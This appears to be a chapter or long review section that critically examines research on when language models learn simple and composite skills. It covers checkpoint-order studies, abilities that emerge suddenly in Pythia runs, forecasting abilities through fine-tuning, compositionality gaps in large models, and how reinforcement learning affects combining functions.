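Most of the networks described so far learned from data that researchers designed. Language models learn mainly through pretraining, in which they predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The tests on celebrity photographs and LiveCodeBench programs used more realistic data, but they did not follow a language model through pretraining.

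Five findings from small networks could carry over, and each needs different evidence:

| Finding in small networks | Evidence that it holds in a language model |
|---|---|
| Networks learn parts before combinations | Combinations appear later than their parts, by more than the scoring alone would cause |
| Composed abilities appear suddenly | A score that gives partial credit jumps within single training runs |
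| Networks have hidden capabilities | A simple intervention works while ordinary prompts fail, but doesn't work on still earlier checkpoints |
| Written steps help with new combinations | The same model does better on new combinations when it can write out the steps |
| A formula predicts when an ability appears | Researchers fix the prediction before testing the models it is about |

### The order in which models learn skills

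In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked when language models learn simple skills and combinations of them. They used models from the OLMo, Pythia and LLM360 projects, which had released checkpoints from throughout pretraining. The models had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. The researchers tested about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training.

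Liu and colleagues tested the models on 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, naming a country's capital or adding two numbers. Another 38 tasks chained simple operations together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", or translating "hola" into English and spelling the result backwards. An answer counted only if it was exactly right. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy passed a threshold, 80% in their main comparison.

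The models learned the tasks in a similar order. Copying came first, followed by simple string operations, then translation and world knowledge, and finally multi-step arithmetic and other hard tasks. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.81, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. It ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 across 45 pairs. (The paper describes nine models, but 45 pairs require ten, and the table of correlations includes an extra Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters.)

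This agreement depends on how one defines learning. When the researchers set the threshold at half of each model's best accuracy on a task, the average correlation fell to 0.53, and for one pair it was only 0.09. They suggest that relative thresholds are misleading because a weak model can pass one without being able to do the task. For example, a model that never gets above 6% would pass at 3%.

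That explanation is reasonable, but fixed thresholds can make the agreement look too strong. Liu and colleagues put all the tasks that a model never learned in a tie for last place. Suppose two models fail to learn the same 30 of 90 tasks and learn the other 60 in unrelated orders. The rank correlation would still be 0.69, because the same 30 tasks are tied for last in both rankings. Comparing only the tasks that every model eventually masters would be more informative, since fixed and relative thresholds are nearly the same for those.

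### Whether combinations come after their parts

Liu and colleagues report that composite tasks emerged no earlier than either of their parts in 54 of 76 cases. The composite came before one of its parts in 19 cases and before both in three.

They don't explain how they got 76 cases from 38 composite tasks. Each case seems to compare a composite with all its parts, because a comparison with only one part could not show the composite coming before "both". They may have counted each composite twice, perhaps for two thresholds or two groups of models, but this is a guess. They had planned to report a different figure, which would have counted every combination of composite, part and model, for a total of hundreds of cases.

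If a composite and its two parts appeared in random order with no ties, the composite would come last a third of the time, or in about 25 of the 76 cases, far fewer than the 54 observed. However, "no earlier" includes ties, and a composite that a model never learns automatically counts as fitting the pattern. Twelve of the 38 composites end with reversing a word, and the models usually scored zero on those throughout training. If all twelve went unlearned and each counts twice, they account for 24 of the 54 cases, and only 30 of the remaining 52 (58%) fit the pattern.

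Much of the remaining order could result from the scoring, as the multiplicative account of Okawa and colleagues suggests. If a model's errors on two parts are independent and its accuracy on each is 85%, its accuracy on the composite is 72%, which is below the 80% threshold. Accuracy on both parts has to reach about 89% before the composite reaches 80%, so the composite would appear later even if combining the parts took no extra learning.

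Researchers could test whether combining abilities takes extra learning by comparing a model's accuracy on each composite task with the product of its accuracies on the parts at each checkpoint. If accuracy on a composite stays well below the product, the model has to learn something beyond the parts. This comparison would also test the multiplicative account, using only the accuracy curves that Liu and colleagues have already measured.

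All three cases in which the composite came before both of its parts involved finding a first letter. In the simple version of this task, the example input is a phrase, "the cat went up the tree", but in the composites it is a single word, so the simple task is not quite the same as the part that the composite needs. Some composites also have shortcuts. "Hello" and "hola" both start with h, so a model can give the first letter of the Spanish word without translating.

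A stable order also doesn't rule out the influence of training data that Ramesh and colleagues found with function chains. The models in the checkpoint study learned from different mixtures, and Crystal's contained much more code than Amber's, but nobody changed a mixture to try to reverse the order in which a model learned two skills.

### Reconstructing a learning curve

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict a composite task's withheld learning curve from the curves of other tasks. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activations at the end of prompts it answered correctly. They then estimated the withheld curve as a weighted combination of the other curves, giving the most weight to tasks whose average activations were most similar to the composite task's.

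The squared correlation between the estimated and actual curves averaged 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. On the task of translating French into English and putting the result in capitals, it reached 0.99 in one model. The test covered 26 of the 38 composite tasks because the researchers had dropped tasks on which accuracy hardly changed.

The method cannot forecast an ability that no available model has yet, because it needs prompts that a model has already answered correctly. The withheld task was also often very similar to other tasks in the set. For example, the curve for translating into capitals could be based partly on the curve for translating into lower case.

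When the researchers used only simple tasks as the basis, the average error rose from about 11 to 24 percentage points, while the average squared correlation fell only from 0.75 to 0.69. Errors in a curve's overall level don't affect correlation, so the simple tasks seem to predict the curve's shape much better than its height. Liu and colleagues take the larger error as evidence of a "composition bottleneck", meaning that composites share something that their parts lack. This fits the idea that combining takes extra learning. But the simple-task basis also had fewer tasks and fewer closely related ones, and removing the same number of tasks at random would show how much that matters.

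### Abilities that appear at random times

An average over many tasks, measured at widely spaced checkpoints, can't show whether an individual ability appears suddenly. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this more closely in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each starting from different random weights. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of training.

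In one task, the prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and the model had to continue with 9. Other tasks included completing a pattern and working out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. The researchers looked for the first checkpoint at which the model gave the correct token the highest probability.

The point in training when models learned to continue the count varied widely between runs of the same size. Some of the smaller models never learned to do it, while all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create this jump.

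The main results use a single prompt for each task. Different prompts can start working at slightly different points in training, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually. Baherwani and colleagues report that their findings also hold with multiple prompts.

To find out what had changed, the researchers ran the same prompt through the checkpoints just before and just after the jump. They focused on attention heads, the units within an attention sublayer that each compute their own attention weights. They replaced the earlier checkpoint's attention weights with those of the later one and left the rest of its computation unchanged. Doing this for just the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the improvement. In the counting task, some of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and others to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, and the model needed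 both kinds.

The earlier checkpoint could evidently copy the right token once its attention pointed there. But the intervention provides much of the solution, because the answer is already in the prompt and the new attention weights point to it. By contrast, Park and colleagues only chose how strongly to push concepts that the network already represented. The attention experiment is therefore good evidence about what the earlier checkpoint lacked, but weaker evidence that it had a hidden capability.

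Baherwani and colleagues used synthetic tasks to study why learning these patterns takes so long. In one task, each of 16 output bits depended on three of 16 input bits, so the network had to find the right three for every output. The loss fell in separate steps as the network found them. When the researchers biased the attention weights towards the right inputs, the network learned almost at once. Longer inputs made the search harder, and more attention heads made it easier, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern.

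Runs with different random seeds learned the output bits in different orders. This does not necessarily conflict with the stable order that Liu and colleagues found, because the output bits were about equally hard. Natural tasks vary much more in difficulty and in how often they occur in text, so models could learn them in a stable order even though the exact timing is partly random.

### Comparing the timing with image generators

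This randomness is consistent with the results of Park and colleagues. The Pythia results on timing come from ordinary prompts, and the timing in the image generators also depended on the seed when the prompts were ordinary. Park and colleagues' interventions, however, began to work at about the same step in every run.

It is not known whether an intervention would make the timing regular in language models. Baherwani and colleagues changed the attention weights only in the checkpoint just before each jump. Applying the same change to every earlier checkpoint in all ten runs would show when it first works. If it first works at a similar step in every run, language models may also acquire an ability at a regular time and become able to use it at a random one. If the timing varies as much as it does without the change, language models differ in this respect from models trained on synthetic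 tasks.

After finding two clusters of runs in small transformers trained on addition, Zhao and colleagues looked for them in pretrained models. Pretraining a model many times would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5 models and replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then trained the models further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, repeating the process 80 times for each mixture.

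When exam questions made up 5% of the training data, most runs of the 500-million-parameter model scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, some runs scored near zero and the others scored at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all runs scored around or above 25%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed less exam data to do equally well. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss, so it was not just an effect of measuring accuracy.

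This is evidence that random differences between runs can determine whether a pretrained model relearns a skill. But the skill that separated the two groups was mainly answering in the right format. The runs also shared nearly all of their pretrained weights, so the experiment cannot show how much complete pretraining runs would differ.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to forecast abilities that current models lack. They found that models begin to perform above chance on a task earlier in pretraining when fine-tuned on it than when only prompted, and that more fine-tuning data moves this point earlier still. They used this shift to estimate when prompting alone would start to work.

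Their equation for performance on a task is

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss and B is roughly the score for guessing. Performance stays at B until the loss falls below E, then rises in a straight line with slope A. Fine-tuning on D examples changes the starting point E according to

E(D) = k (log D)^α + C

The researchers estimated the constants from many fine-tuning runs with different amounts of data. They then extended the curve down to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt.

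To test this, they fitted the curve to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an open-weight language model. They compared the predictions with results from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions on four benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of school maths problems called GSM8K. All four predicted starting points were within 0.1 of the true loss. When they left out the later checkpoints, they could predict the starting point for MMLU and GSM8K from models trained with about a quarter of the necessary computation. The other two benchmarks required about half.

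An error of 0.1 in the loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. In a separate forecast, Snell and colleagues estimated that Llama 2 would start to solve a hard set of programming problems at a loss 0.15 below that of its largest version, which has 70 billion parameters, and that this would take about 325 billion parameters. At that rate, an error of 0.1 corresponds to nearly a factor of three in model size. Nobody can check the forecast directly, because Meta did not release a Llama 2 model of that size.

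The method also doesn't show whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it, and Snell and colleagues say they don't know. Even their smaller fine-tuning sets had hundreds of examples, which contain far more information than an exaggerated colour prompt. The researchers warn that fine-tuning may be less effective when a task combines many skills, which is the main case of interest in studying composition.

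The models Snell and colleagues studied are old now, and later studies have made forecasting look harder. Snell and colleagues looked for a single point at which an ability appears, but Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a forecast should also give the probability that a training run succeeds, along with how well a successful run performs. In the addition experiment, some runs succeeded once the transformer had three layers, but most succeeded only in larger networks. Someone who trained one network of each size could easily have concluded that the task required a larger network than it did.

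None of these studies tests the square-root law that Lubana and colleagues derived from percolation theory. Park, Lee and colleagues came closer when they gave Llama a list of moves around an invented grid, but they measured how much text the model needed in its prompt rather than how much training.

A proper test could continue pretraining a small language model on text about invented entities and properties. It should vary the number of properties over a much wider range than Lubana and colleagues did. With 16 times as many properties, an exponent of 0.5 would delay the transition by a factor of 4, and an exponent of 0.67 by a factor of 6.3. Each version would need several random seeds, since the timing might vary between runs by as much as the effect.

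### How pretrained models combine two functions

Researchers can also test whether finished models combine skills they have separately. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave models two-step tasks, such as going from a book to its author and then to the author's birth year. They measured the compositionality gap, which is the share of items where a model gets both steps right separately but the combination wrong.

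For the Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% across 18 tasks. On a smaller set of four tasks, larger models did better, but the improvement slowed with size:

| Models compared | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters | from 72% to 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | from 74% to 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, R1 | from 41% to 31% |
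| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | from 49% to 18% |

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the last two rows fit the finding that written steps help. But reasoning models also receive extra training, and OpenAI does not publish the details of its models, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of written steps. Comparing the same model with and without them would isolate it better. Most prompts also gave ten solved examples without naming the two functions, so a model could fail because it inferred the wrong task from the examples.

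These figures are for models from 2024 and 2025. The gap has probably narrowed since then, judging by the LessWrong test of Gemini 3 Pro, although that test used different questions.

Khandelwal and Pavlick then looked inside the models with the logit lens, which Ramesh and colleagues had used on function chains. For some tasks, the intermediate answer became readable before the final one. When a model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of a word, for example, the English opposite appeared first. For other tasks, the intermediate answer never became readable, even when the final answer was correct. When a model had to give the birth year of a film's director, for example, the director's name did not appear.

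Most items fell clearly into one group or the other, but whether the intermediate answer was readable had little connection with accuracy. Geometry was a better predictor of the direct route. If adding roughly the same vector to each input's representation gave the representation of its answer, the model usually showed no sign of the intermediate step.

This matters for any test of the order in which models learn abilities. An experimenter sees "film to director to birth year" as a combination of two functions, but a model may have learned it as a single function, in which case there is no reason to expect it to learn the parts first. A missing signal in the logit lens is weak evidence by itself, but Khandelwal and Pavlick found similar patterns with a second method, and their interventions on the intermediate representations supported the distinction between combining two functions and computing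 a single one.

### Written steps and reinforcement learning

Language models are now trained further after pretraining, which could add composed abilities they lacked. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, studied this with chains of string functions. They first fine-tuned a language model on correct solutions with the steps written out. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tried problems itself and received a reward whenever its final string was right.

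There were 24 functions, and the training chains in the main experiment had three steps. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, the researchers compared two kinds of reinforcement learning on new chains with four steps:

| Training | Accuracy on new four-step chains |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 4.8% |
| Followed by reinforcement learning on single functions | 14.8% |
| Followed by reinforcement learning on three-step chains | 42.6% |

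As in Ramesh and colleagues' experiment, training on single functions did not prepare a model well for combining them. Kong and colleagues removed eight functions from the reinforcement learning stage. Adding them back only as single functions did little to improve accuracy on longer chains, but adding chains that contained them restored much of the lost accuracy.

Written steps were not enough in this experiment, though. In one comparison, the fine-tuned model got 83% of familiar three-step chains right but only 22% of new ones, even though its training had covered every function. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on new chains to 55%. It worked best when the chains used for reinforcement learning did not overlap with those used for fine-tuning, which suggests the model benefited from having to find new combinations.

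The score on new chains is far below the nearly perfect scores of Ramesh and colleagues' step-by-step networks. One difference is that Kong and colleagues' model also had to learn different ways of passing results between steps, such as using the outputs of both earlier steps. Their comparison of reinforcement learning with fine-tuning alone is less reliable than their comparison of training on single functions with training on chains. The reinforcement-learning models had more training than the fine-tuned model, whereas the single-function and chain models both trained for 300 steps.

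Kong and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Qwen3-4B by comparing two released versions on 643 maths problems. The version with more reinforcement learning combined short sequences of reasoning steps in more varied ways. This is weak evidence that this version had learned to recombine skills, because the two may differ in other ways and more varied solutions are not necessarily new combinations.

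### What could help or prevent transfer

The findings most likely to transfer to large pretrained models are those that follow from the transformer's design rather than a particular dataset. One is the depth argument. Whatever text a model has learned from, answering in one pass requires the second function to be in a layer late enough to use the first function's output. This could be why larger models, which usually have more layers, have smaller compositionality gaps, although they also learn more from their data.

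Encouragingly, some results also recur in very different settings. Zhao and colleagues found two clusters of runs in both addition and exam questions, and Baherwani and colleagues linked sudden improvement to attention patterns in both synthetic tasks and Pythia. But neither pair of experiments tests whether a model combines abilities it learned separately, so they are better evidence about sudden onset than about composition.

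Natural concepts are a bigger problem because thousands of properties are correlated in ordinary text, and nobody has a complete list of them. A model can use these correlations instead of combining anything, as with "hello" and "hola". Until researchers can identify the concepts the model uses, they have no obvious way to start making predictions based on the number of concepts or the distance between them.

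Training on mixed data could help or hinder learning. Because many skills share a model's limited capacity, the model might learn some of them later and at less predictable times. But web text contains problems of many lengths and difficulties, and the proof by Wang, Nichani and colleagues suggests that such a mixture helps. Small experiments that train on chains of only one length may therefore underestimate how well language models learn.

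Most of the available evidence is limited in scale. Liu and colleagues' study of the order of learning stops at 13 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, and the experiment on random timing stops at 410 million parameters. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested much larger models, but only after training had finished, so they couldn't determine when an ability appeared. An ability that appears at random in small models may appear reliably in large ones, as continuing the count did between 14 million and 160 million parameters. Harder abilities could still appear at random in the largest models, but testing this would require several full training runs of a very expensive model.

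Liu and colleagues followed only pretraining, but Kong and colleagues' model gained much of its ability to combine functions later. Composite skills that seem to be missing at the end of pretraining could therefore appear during reinforcement learning, possibly in a different order from the one seen in pretraining. Running the same 91 tasks on checkpoints from both stages would show whether the order still holds.
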